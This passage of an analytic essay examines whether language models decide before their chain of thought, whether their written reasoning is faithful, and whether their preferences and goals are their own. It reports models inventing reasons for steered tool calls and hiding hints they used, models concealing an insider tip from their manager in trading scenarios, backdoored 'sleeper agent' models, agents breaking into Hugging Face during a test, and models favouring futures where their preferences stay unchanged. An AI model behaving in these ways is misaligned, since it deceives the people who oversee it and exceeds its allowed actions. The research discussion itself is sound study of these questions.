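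In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that the tool could not play music and told the user so. With steering, it again noted that the request was for music, not volume, but concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and did so.

Two other language models, used as judges, compared the steered reasoning with the original. Their classifications matched in 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool on the When2Call prompts. In 53 of these, the steered reasoning included invented facts, settings or user wishes that supported the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it, as in the "Baby Shark" example.

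When models were steered away from tools, by contrast, the judges mostly found longer, more hesitant reasoning, or reasoning in which the model argued for one action and then switched to another. In one case, the model had been about to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton, but under steering it considered at length whether the user should also have named the state, and ended by asking her for more information. The evidence that models make up reasons for a decision imposed on them is therefore much stronger for added tool calls than for suppressed ones.

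Steering flipped fewer decisions when Qwen3-4B answered without a chain of thought. On the When2Call prompts, 29% of decisions flipped towards calling a tool, compared with 62% when the model reasoned first. This is surprising if the reasoning only explains a decision the model has already made. The researchers added the steering vector at every token the model wrote, so a longer text gave the vector more chances to influence the decision. Sentences that already favoured a call also became input to later passes. In this experiment, the reasoning seems to have helped the steering change the decision.

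### Early answers on four kinds of question

Deciding whether to use a volume control takes little calculation. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar test on tasks that differ in how much reasoning helps. They used five chat models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. The models had to answer yes or no to four kinds of question:

- whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima
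- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible
- whether a statement about the order of some objects follows from a description.

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at the colon. For questions the models had answered correctly, Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with either three dots or a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. The table shows averages over the five models.

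| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | AUC of the early probe | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sport | 9.4 points | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 and reasoning helped most on average. Cox and colleagues conclude that on this task the models work out the answer during the chain of thought. That fits the theory about serial computation, but the benefit of reasoning was only loosely related to how hard the answers were to predict. Reasoning helped almost as much with sport, where the probes did well. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, rising from 65% to 90%, but its answers were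 also the easiest to predict.

### Decodable and decided

Esakkiraja and colleagues take their results as evidence that models can decide before they reason. A successful probe alone is not enough to support that inference. A waiter might predict, 19 times out of 20, that a regular customer will order the fish. The customer still reads the menu, and one evening she sees lobster on it and orders that instead. The waiter knew her inclination, but she had not decided before she sat down.

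A probe can also predict a model's decision by detecting features of the prompt rather than a decision the model has already made. Some prompts in When2Call offer no tools, and a probe that detected this could predict that the model would not call one. The outcome can be predictable from the prompt before the model has worked it out, just as the product of 47 and 38 is fixed before anyone calculates it.

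Running the same prompt many times would help to show whether the prompt fixes the model's answer or only makes it more likely. Before the model samples its first token, its activations depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in every run. If the model calls a tool in 70 runs out of 100, those early activations cannot have determined the choice. The difference must come from the random sampling and the text that followed from it. If the model calls the tool in all 100 runs, the outcome was predictable, but the model may still have needed the reasoning to reach it, as with the multiplication.

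Researchers have to change the reasoning to find out whether it matters, as Cox and colleagues did. On the anachronisms task, early probes predicted the answer almost perfectly, and the models rarely changed their answer when dots replaced the reasoning. Yet faulty reasoning overturned 68% of their correct answers. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that later text can overturn it, so "inclination" is a better word for it than "decision".

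The result is limited because another model, GPT-5, wrote the faulty reasoning by making small changes to the original text. The chat models might rarely write anything so misleading themselves, in which case they would nearly always give the answer they first leaned towards. The experiment shows that the answer could still change, but it does not measure how often the models change it on their own.

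A poor probe result can mislead in the other direction. On logical deduction, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B had an AUC of only 0.69, but replacing the reasoning with dots changed none of the 50 answers that the researchers tested. The model could evidently reach these answers without written steps. It may have computed them in the few passes after the dots, or the earlier activations may have encoded them in a form that a simple probe could not detect.

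Changing a model's answer by steering also does not show that the answer was fixed in advance. Both teams computed their vectors from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding them while the model wrote, including when it wrote its answer.

Some of Cox and colleagues' examples suggest that the vector acted directly on the answer. One steered model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. A better test would add the vector only up to the first reasoning token. If the answer still flipped, that would show that the early activations have a lasting influence.

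Strong steering can also flip answers by damaging the reasoning. Cox and colleagues argue against this explanation because random vectors of the same size flipped fewer answers, and because many steered texts argued coherently from a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But when they had a judge reclassify a random sample of 200 flipped answers to check its consistency, it placed more than half in the category for false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them. Damage probably explains a good part of the flips, but not why the steering vectors flipped more answers than random ones.

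The five chat models had no special training in reasoning. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the early probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. They suggest that reasoning models reach more of their answers in the written reasoning. The steering result only weakly supports this, because the model's design may require a different steering technique. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments for that reason.

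When a language model adds two numbers, probes can read a carry from its activations much more easily than researchers can use that carry to control the answer. In 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, so a 1 carries into the tens. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that probes could read such carries in Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. He then replaced some activations with those from a matched problem in which the carry was the opposite. If the model used the carry as a person does on paper, only one digit of its answer should have changed. This never happened in 64 pairs of problems. A method that learned which part of the activations to swap succeeded in 12.5% of cases at best. The model may store the carry in several places, or the interventions may have missed the right one.

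### Answers that change during the reasoning

Researchers can also interrupt the reasoning to track how the model's answer develops. They cut the text off after each sentence, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model writes next. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, much as a student would write something down if the exam ended early.

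Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this with several open reasoning models. In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed during the reasoning for only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Their title takes this as the general rule, but the average covers very different tasks. If we ignore changes that lasted only a few sentences, the shares were:

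- 1% when the model had to pick a tool
- 33% for multiple-choice questions
- 37% when it had to write a search query
- 77% for mathematics problems with a numerical answer.

Removing all the reasoning lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points on the mathematics problems and about 15 on the multiple-choice questions. On Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of much harder questions, the answer changed in just over half of cases. "Decide early and explain later" therefore fairly describes picking a tool, but not solving an equation. Esakkiraja and colleagues found early signals of a decision much like picking a tool, so generalising from them to mathematics would be a mistake.

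In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, answered easy and hard questions. The easy ones came from MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and the hard ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, made the model answer early, and had another language model, the monitor, read the text and report whether it had reached an answer.

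The probe was accurate almost from the start on the recall questions, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On the hard questions, the probe and the monitor both began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between their rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

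Reasoning has been called "performative" when a model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer that is already clear from its activations. Asked what the phrase "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A probe of its activations was more than 90% confident of the final answer throughout.

In another case, the answer did change as DeepSeek-R1 worked out what a line of code would print in Python 3. The model first favoured the answer that would be right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model began to discuss the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. If the researchers had stopped at step 37, the probe would have given 90% confidence to an answer that the model was about to drop.

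Such reversals suggest that phrases like "wait" or "let me reconsider" may reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues say in their abstract that these turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a great deal. Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 on the recall questions show a weaker pattern, with turning points making up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout and 4.5% in the rest. They also found that neither the turning point in the text nor the shift in the probe's prediction consistently came first. Words of doubt are therefore only weak evidence that the answer is still open.

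Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence in a model's reasoning at which its answer settles. They used three reasoning models and kept only cases in which reasoning had clearly improved the answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. Gemma 4 typically reached this point after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68%.

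To check that the earlier text mattered more, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the jump and cut off the rest, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole text and changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

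Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. Their own figures suggest a weaker conclusion. Changing half of the numbers in the later text altered 28% of the answers even though the earlier text was intact, so the model was still using the later text. In ordinary runs the later text agrees with the answer and doesn't change it, but it could have changed the answer if it had disagreed.

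In many of the mathematics problems, GPT-OSS 20B passed through one or more other answers, with an average probability of 0.69, before the jump. Separate runs on the same problem mostly went through the same answers. This resembles considering options one after another, as the officer with the harnesses did. However, the interruption may also come halfway through a calculation. If the model has just written "47 + 38 = 85" and still has to double the result, it may give 85 when forced to answer, without having considered 85 as the solution.

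### Whether the content of the text matters

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the content of the text may not matter. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) gives two explanations for why writing helps. One is that the text states useful facts and intermediate results. The other is that every extra token gives the network another forward pass, whatever the token is. If the second explanation is right, the model may be working towards its answer while it writes, but we could not learn how by reading the text.

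Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, provide the best evidence that the content of written reasoning can be unimportant. They trained transformers from scratch on problems paired with the steps and solutions of a formal solver, a conventional program whose steps anyone can check. These models did much better than ones trained on solutions alone, but sometimes reached a correct solution through invalid steps. Other models, trained on steps unrelated to the problem they accompanied, did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

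A correct answer after a page of reasoning does not prove that the reasoning led to it. But the models that show this were trained from the start to produce solutions after irrelevant steps. A chat model learns from text in which the steps are usually relevant to the answer, so it may come to rely on them.

An earlier result that seems similar is much weaker evidence. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) found that language models lost little accuracy when the worked examples in their prompt contained invalid reasoning. However, the models mostly wrote sound steps of their own instead of copying the bad reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that they can ignore a bad example, but it does not show whether they need sound steps to answer accurately.

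Several experiments suggest that the content of written reasoning affects the answers of models trained on ordinary text. When Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in the reasoning, its length stayed nearly the same but many answers changed. Dalton took chains of thought from three successive stages of Olmo-3's post-training and gave each to the models from the other stages. All the models did best with the text from the last stage, in which the developers used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Since the same model did better or worse depending on which model's reasoning it received, the text must have carried something useful.

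The activations at each written token can also contain more information than the word itself. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports that copying activations from individual reasoning tokens into another run sometimes led the model to a correct solution, even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one. Later forward passes can use both the tokens and the activations that earlier passes computed at them, so the decision need not be made entirely in the words or entirely in a single pass.

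### Invented reasons in people

The model that set the volume to 100 gave a bad reason for something the steering had made it do. People also invent reasons for choices, sometimes for choices they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

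People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to about a quarter. The rest usually explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked was not wearing any. The explanations were about as confident and detailed as those for real choices. The researchers call this choice blindness.

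A model that invented its reasons may still have made a choice. Johansson and Hall's participants chose a face each time, even though they gave false explanations afterwards. A made-up reason is evidence about the explanation, so we need other evidence to find out whether there was a choice.

The comparison is a weaker guide to how chains of thought work. Johansson and Hall changed only what people believed they had chosen, whereas Esakkiraja and colleagues interfered with the process that produced the choice. Johansson and Hall's participants also explained their choice after making it, when the explanation could no longer affect which face they picked. A chain of thought comes before the answer and feeds into it, so an invented premise can make the answer wrong.

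Preferences between faces are also quick judgements that people often cannot explain. People may invent reasons for them without doing the same when they explain why they bought a house or ordered a crew out of a burning building. Similarly, predictable answers to questions about anachronisms do not show that answers to logic puzzles are predictable.

People also invent reasons for their decisions, but that does not make a model's explanation trustworthy. Models leave out the real causes of their answers even without steering. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who slipped hints into questions and found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they had demonstrably used only 25 to 39% of the time. Suppose a bank uses such a model to assess loans, and the model rejects an applicant and gives her income as the reason in its written reasoning. A human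 loan officer might have invented that reason too, but the applicant still needs to know whether it is true. The bank can learn more by raising the income on the application and rerunning the model several times than by reading the explanation.

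## Whether the preferences and goals are the network's own

People and models can both invent reasons for their choices, so researchers often infer a model's preferences from what it chooses rather than from how it explains itself. They ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether a single ranking explains all the answers. If so, it is natural to say that the model prefers some outcomes to others. It is harder to say whether those preferences are its own, because developers trained it, users instruct it, and it may only be playing a character.

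### From pairs of options to a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a method called forced choice in *Utility Engineering*. They gave a model descriptions of two states of the world, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer with only "A" or "B". One description was "You receive a pet parrot".

Such preferences can form a ranking only if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means, for example, that a model that prefers a parrot to a piano, and a piano to a bicycle, also prefers the parrot to the bicycle. If it preferred the bicycle to the parrot, its preferences would run in a circle and couldn't be ranked. When both conditions hold, researchers can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the preferred outcome always has the higher utility.

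In practice a model may pick the parrot in one run and the piano in the next. Mazeika and colleagues therefore recorded how often it picked each option and fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average, μ, with a variance, σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

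Suppose every variance is 0.5, so the square root is 1. A model picks the parrot over the piano 69% of the time and the piano over the bicycle 84% of the time. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(1) is 0.84, the parrot's average utility is 0.5 above the piano's, and the piano's is 1 above the bicycle's. Only differences matter, so we can set the bicycle at 0, the piano at 1 and the parrot at 1.5. From these utilities we can predict that the model will pick the parrot over the bicycle 93% of the time, because Φ(1.5) is 0.93.

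The table compares a model that does this with one that picks the parrot over the bicycle only 40% of the time. For the second model, the fit spreads the error equally over the three differences in utility.

| Choice | Consistent model | Fitted | Circular model | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot over piano | 69% | 69% | 69% | 47% |
| Piano over bicycle | 84% | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| Parrot over bicycle | 93% | 93% | 40% | 63% |

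No set of utilities can reproduce the circular model's answers, and the best compromise even puts the piano slightly above the parrot. Many patterns of answers would not allow a good fit, so a good fit is a real finding about a model's answers.

### Coherent answers in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 500 outcomes and 23 language models. The larger models were more decisive, and utilities predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. A model that answered at random would produce them in 25% of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Even the consistent model in the table would produce them in about 8% if we drew one answer for each pair, so a rate below 1% requires firm answers as well as a consistent order.

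The researchers ran two further tests of whether the utilities fit together as a rational chooser's should. A rational chooser values a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, so a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should be worth halfway between the value of $100 and the value of nothing. The larger models came closer to this. They also tended to value situations by their probable results, as someone values a means to an end. This second pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities in the analysis with unrealistic ones.

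Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". How strong a claim this is depends on what it takes to have a goal. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts accounts that require only a certain pattern of behaviour with accounts that require real internal representations. The fitted utilities are good evidence of such a pattern. To test for internal representations, Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, which could predict the utilities from the models' activations and were more accurate in larger models. But a probe cannot show that the model uses this information when it chooses.

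In their most disturbing result, they report that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model never stated that rate. The researchers asked it to compare different numbers of lives, fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b for each country, where N is the number of lives, and calculated which numbers would have equal utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b.

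A small a can make this rate extreme. If the difference in b is 0.46, the rate is about 3 to 1 when a is 0.4 and about 10 to 1 when a is 0.2. A model whose answers hardly depend on the number of lives will therefore seem to value one country's people far above another's, even if it favours the first country's people only slightly. The result is still evidence of a bias, but the figure of ten may partly reflect the model's indifference to the number of lives.

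### Order, wording and behaviour

A model may also pick an option because it comes first. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found in 2023 that reordering the options in multiple-choice tests could change language models' scores a great deal. To correct for this, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. Averaging cancels the effect of order, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent, which is reasonable. But the average doesn't show how large the effect was. An average of 69% for the parrot could come from a model that picks it 69% of the time in either position, or from one that picks it every time it comes first and 38% of the time when it comes second.

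Wording also affects the preferences a model expresses. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that the cultural values language models seemed to express varied with the question format. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, found that wording had a large effect on two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played an automated trading system that had bought shares after a secret tip about a merger. The system's manager then asked about the tip. Shkolnikov measured the probabilities of the truthful and the concealing answer directly, so random sampling could not affect the result.

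Both models leaned more towards concealment when Amy did not already know about the tip, by an average of 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The effect was much larger when answering "yes" meant admitting the tip (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than when answering "no" did (8 points and 1 point). A study that used only one of these wordings would have reached a very different conclusion about how strongly the models prefer to conceal things from people who don't know about them.

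Researchers also need to know whether preferences in a questionnaire predict anything outside it. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the utilities they had fitted. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, which is some evidence that the utilities are not just a product of the A-or-B format. However, the match was imperfect, and the test covered only stated choices, not actions.

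Shkolnikov's experiments can also test whether an objective in the prompt predicts what a model does. In some runs he told Alpha that its objective was to maximise quarterly returns. Concealing the tip preserved the profits under one rule and forfeited them under another. A model guided by the objective should have concealed more under the first rule and less under the second. Instead, the objective increased concealment under both rules, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 points for Qwen.

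The instruction may have evoked a familiar type, the greedy trader who hides things, without making the model calculate what would make money. But Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because his checks suggested that the models had not reliably taken in the rule about profits. The models may therefore have misunderstood how to serve the objective.

Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reviews the evidence on whether language models have stable dispositions to act and finds it inconclusive, though more favourable in situations that game theory studies. A stronger test would use a questionnaire to estimate a model's utilities for a set of outcomes, then give the same model tools and tasks in which its actions bring about some of those outcomes instead of others. A model that said it preferred one charity to another, for example, would pass if it also sent that charity more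 of a budget it controlled when nobody had asked about its preferences.

### The source of a deceptive objective

Even if a model's preferences control what it does, someone else may have supplied them. Shkolnikov argues that current experiments on deception cannot rule this out, even when they find a real causal mechanism.

Amy's knowledge, for instance, changed how much the models leaned towards concealing the tip, although in this experiment concealment made no difference to the profits. So whether a falsehood could mislead her was among the causes of the models' preference. Shkolnikov accepts this as evidence of a mechanism relevant to deception. To look for the source of the strategy, he compared prompts that added progressively more:

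1. The first gave the model only the role of Alpha.
2. The second added the objective of preserving the profits, and a rule that admitting the tip would forfeit them.
3. The third also told the model to describe the trade as a result of public analysis and leave out the tip.

The preference for concealment rose by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen between the second prompt and the third. A motive and an opportunity therefore had less effect than an explicit strategy. If a model concealed the tip after the first prompt alone, it could still have learned the strategy from its training text, which contains many descriptions of dishonest traders.

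Shkolnikov generalises from cases like this. A model's response depends on its training and its input. Sampling can affect which response comes out, but it does not supply an objective. An objective from the prompt or the training can therefore fully explain the behaviour, and the behaviour gives no evidence of a further objective of the model's own. He calls this an identifiability problem, meaning that the data fit two explanations equally well. Like Davidson, he holds that an objective explains an action only if it helped to cause it, but he adds that agency requires the objective to be the system's own.

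The argument is convincing for objectives in the prompt. A model that conceals a tip because its instructions say so resembles a person reading from a script, and researchers can test this by deleting the instructions. The argument also applies to the software around the model, often called a harness, which runs the model repeatedly, returns the results of its actions and may send it back to work when it fails a check. If the model stops pursuing a task once researchers remove the harness, the persistence came from the harness. But as Shkolnikov notes, if the model continues, that does not show that it has an objective of its own, because a language model keeps producing text until it draws a stop token, with or without an objective.

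The argument is weaker when it treats training as an outside source in the same way. Training produces the weights, and without them there is no network to have objectives. If everything that comes from training counts as someone else's, then a trained network has no objectives of its own by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Whether an objective is stored in a network's weights is a separate question from whether the network originated it. In the "sleeper agent" experiments of 2024, researchers trained models to behave deceptively in certain circumstances, and the behaviour survived later safety training. The disposition was clearly stored in the weights but originated with the researchers.

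If an objective is stored in the weights, it should influence the model across many prompts and roles, including ones that don't support it, and with different harnesses or none. The model should find new ways to pursue the objective when researchers block the old ones, and should give up something its instructions ask for to achieve it. Researchers should also be able to locate a representation of the objective and change it, and the model's behaviour should then shift in all these settings to suit the new objective. Each of these results would be evidence that the objective is in the weights, because it would make the behaviour harder to explain by the prompt alone.

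Shkolnikov suggests that agency might also require learning through interaction with the physical world, because this brings in influences that engineers did not construct. But this reason does not obviously require the world to be physical. Millions of users also send chat models messages that no engineer planned, and developers train models on some of those conversations.

### The argument from life

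Some philosophers think that only living things can originate goals, so better experiments on language models would not help settle whether a network's goals are its own. A philosopher makes this kind of argument in *Do AI agents have minds?*, an Information Age article that first appeared in The Conversation.

The article begins with Franz Brentano's view that mental states are always about something. It argues that perceiving or thinking about a thing means trying to pick it out, which requires a goal, so a system without goals of its own has no mental states. A language model working on a task can set itself subgoals that nobody expected, but these have a point only because of the task that people gave it. Similarly, a footballer's run past a defender makes sense only because he wants to score, and putting a ball over a line makes sense only as part of football.

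Living things, by contrast, have to keep rebuilding their own bodies to stay alive. According to the article, goals grow out of this process, starting with simple signals about food and warmth, then pain and pleasure, and eventually symbolic thought. A model's processing has no comparable connection to the hardware it runs on. We therefore have more reason to think that an ant is conscious than that a language model is, though an artificial form of life might one day be conscious.

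The argument is most persuasive about what is at stake. An ant that fails to find food dies, but a model's weights don't change if it gives bad answers all week. However, the article's conclusion depends on the stronger claim that goals can arise only from the need to survive, and a history of how they arose in animals does not establish that. People also pursue goals that work against staying alive. A hunger striker's goal may have developed out of capacities that once served survival, but it is still her own even though it no longer serves that purpose.

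Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, reaches a similar conclusion about present systems but does not make life a requirement. He holds that organisms have purposes of their own, while AI agents currently act for purposes imposed from outside, even when they pursue goals that nobody wanted them to have. But he says that the source of an organism's own purposes is not unique to living things, and that AI systems could develop in this direction and already show "tiny hints" of it. He also thinks that developers could choose to build increasingly powerful tools instead.

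### Three conditions for autonomous agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, work out the difference between organisms and language models in more detail. They draw on embodied theories of mind, which explain minds through the activity of living bodies, and conclude that language models do not meet the conditions for autonomous agency:

- **Individuality:** an agent is the product of its own activity. A bacterium builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. A language model does not produce itself, and its activity does not even directly affect it.
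- **Normativity:** an agent generates its own norms or goals. Sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium needs it to keep going. For a language model, the loss and the rewards that developers choose define success.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** an agent is the origin and lasting source of its interaction with its environment. A chat model waits for a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models fail this condition only partially.

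They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks that are structured like purposeful activity without having a purpose itself. They also argue that people who dismiss these systems as mere statistics tend to overlook how much the technology can change human life. When a person works closely with a model, they argue, the two can produce a new form of agency in which the model helps to form the person's intentions, whereas older tools only helped to carry them out.

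Engineering has made two of the conditions less clear-cut. During reinforcement learning, a model's activity changes the model through the rewards for its outputs, though this doesn't usually happen afterwards. A harness that keeps a model running for days, with stored notes and access to tools, also makes it a more lasting source of interaction than a chatbot that answers one message. Normativity matters most, and it is a version of the question of who supplied the goals.

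### Goals that people are given

People get their goals from outside too. Evolution gave us hunger and a fear of heights. Parents and teachers pass on religions, ambitions and manners. A nurse takes a patient's blood pressure because a doctor asked her to. If coming from outside were enough to make a goal someone else's, people would have almost no goals of their own.

This reply defeats any argument that relies on origin alone, including the inference in *Do AI agents have minds?* that a system's main goals are not its own because people set them. The footballer did not invent football, and his father may have pushed him into it, but he can still want to score. The reply also counts against a sceptic's argument, discussed in *Machine Intentions*, that an artefact cannot act of its own accord because its design completely determines its purpose. That premise is doubtful for trained networks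 anyway, since designers do not specify what the networks learn.

A preference can be a person's own even if someone else planned it. Suppose that two parents choose an embryo for its musical potential and raise their daughter to love the piano. Her love of the piano is still hers, even though her parents planned it from the start. The same reply applies to a defender of the argument who might say that developers deliberately give a model its goals, whereas evolution intends nothing.

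Another possible difference is that people can refuse. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* defines agency as the capacity to originate goals. A simple test it cites is whether one can refuse a task because of one's own values or interests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The essay treats the attack as obedience because the agents were serving the goal they had been given.

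Yet the essay also reports that a minority of the agents refused to take part because they considered the attack "unethical" and outside their task. These agents appear to pass the test. Even if their values came from post-training, a nurse's reasons for refusing an order also come from her upbringing and professional training. If the test requires values that originate in the agent, refusing can't show whether the agent passes.

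The distinction is better based on what people do with their goals after acquiring them. They keep some for decades, weigh them against one another, and drop those that conflict with something they care about more. Butlin's account of desire includes a condition of this kind. According to Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland write in *The Emergent Mind* that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own", while human brains have systems that let a goal shape planning and reasoning over many years. Suri thinks engineers could build such systems into AI. If he is right, the design of today's AI is enough to explain why it lacks them, without appealing to the fact that it isn't alive.

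Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models prefer to keep their existing preferences. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model favoured those futures. Larger models favoured them less when the preference was strong. People are often averse to losing their deepest commitments too. However, the researchers say this does not show that models actively resist such changes. A developer can retrain a model, or an operator can rewrite its instructions, without its agreement.

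The argument from life still has some force, because it rests on what an organism has to lose as well as on where its goals came from. An ant's hunger came from evolution, but the ant itself starves if it doesn't eat. Having something to lose matters a great deal to whether anything can go well or badly for a language model. It matters less to whether the model has a goal that controls its behaviour, since a system could pursue something persistently and inventively without any stake in the outcome.

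### The network and the characters it plays

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested in *Nature* that a chat model is better understood as playing a character than as a single entity with preferences. The network is trained on the words of countless people, real and fictional, and can continue text in the manner of any of them. Post-training and the prompt make one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the rest. If the assistant writes that it does not want to be shut down, that is in keeping with the character, and we need not suppose that the network wants anything.

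An actor who plays Macbeth has wants of his own, separate from Macbeth's desire for the crown. Shanahan's group denied that the network has anything similar behind its roles. In the group's view, users who trick a chat model into dropping its polite manner bring out another character, not the network's true self. The group warned that a system playing a character bent on survival could still do as much harm as a person who really wanted to survive, if the system can act in the world.

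They illustrated the view with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object at the start. A model may reply that it has thought of one without having settled on any. If the user regenerates the model's last reply, the new reply may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

In a similar test, Shkolnikov showed a model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly, and had it reply only "DONE". The text and activations up to that point were the same in every run, but when he later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten. If he stated a secret choice in the prompt, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so it could recall a secret choice when there was one. Once it had named an option itself, it stuck to it about 99% of the time. Before it named an option, neither the network nor the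 character had made the particular choice that the answer reported.

Preferences can be more stable than this, but many of them also depend on the character. To compare models' political values with those of real people, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, so one set of weights produced many different sets of preferences. When they questioned a model without assigning it a role, they were measuring the preferences of the character it plays by default. They also found that larger models had more similar preferences, even across companies, and suspect this is because their training text overlaps. The models may have learned to play similar characters.

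In another experiment, Shkolnikov tried to separate the character from the network. He told each model that Alpha and its portfolio were fictional, and that "your own performance" would be scored separately. He set the two objectives against each other, for example by making concealment increase Alpha's profits but lower the model's score. Both objectives influenced the answers, but the score had the larger effect, about 6 points compared with 1 in Gemma and 11 compared with 3 in Qwen.

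The prompt supplied both objectives, so this result is weak evidence that the model has a goal of its own behind the character it plays. The "you" who wants a good score may just be a second character, someone taking a test. Shkolnikov does not claim to have found an objective that belongs to the model, and he warns that the stakes for Alpha and for the model were not comparable.

A more informative experiment would have one network play many characters, such as a miser, a saint and a bored clerk, and fit utilities to each. Preferences that changed with the character would belong to the characters. If a preference persisted in every character, even where it didn't fit, we would have good reason to attribute it to the network. Refusing to help with biological weapons might be an example, since developers try to train chat models to refuse in any role.

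By this standard, it is doubtful that the agents that objected to the attack on Hugging Face were expressing the network's own preference. If they ran on the same weights as the agents that joined in, the network had no settled preference against taking part, and the objection belonged to the characters that developed in those runs.

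## The argument that sampling is not choosing

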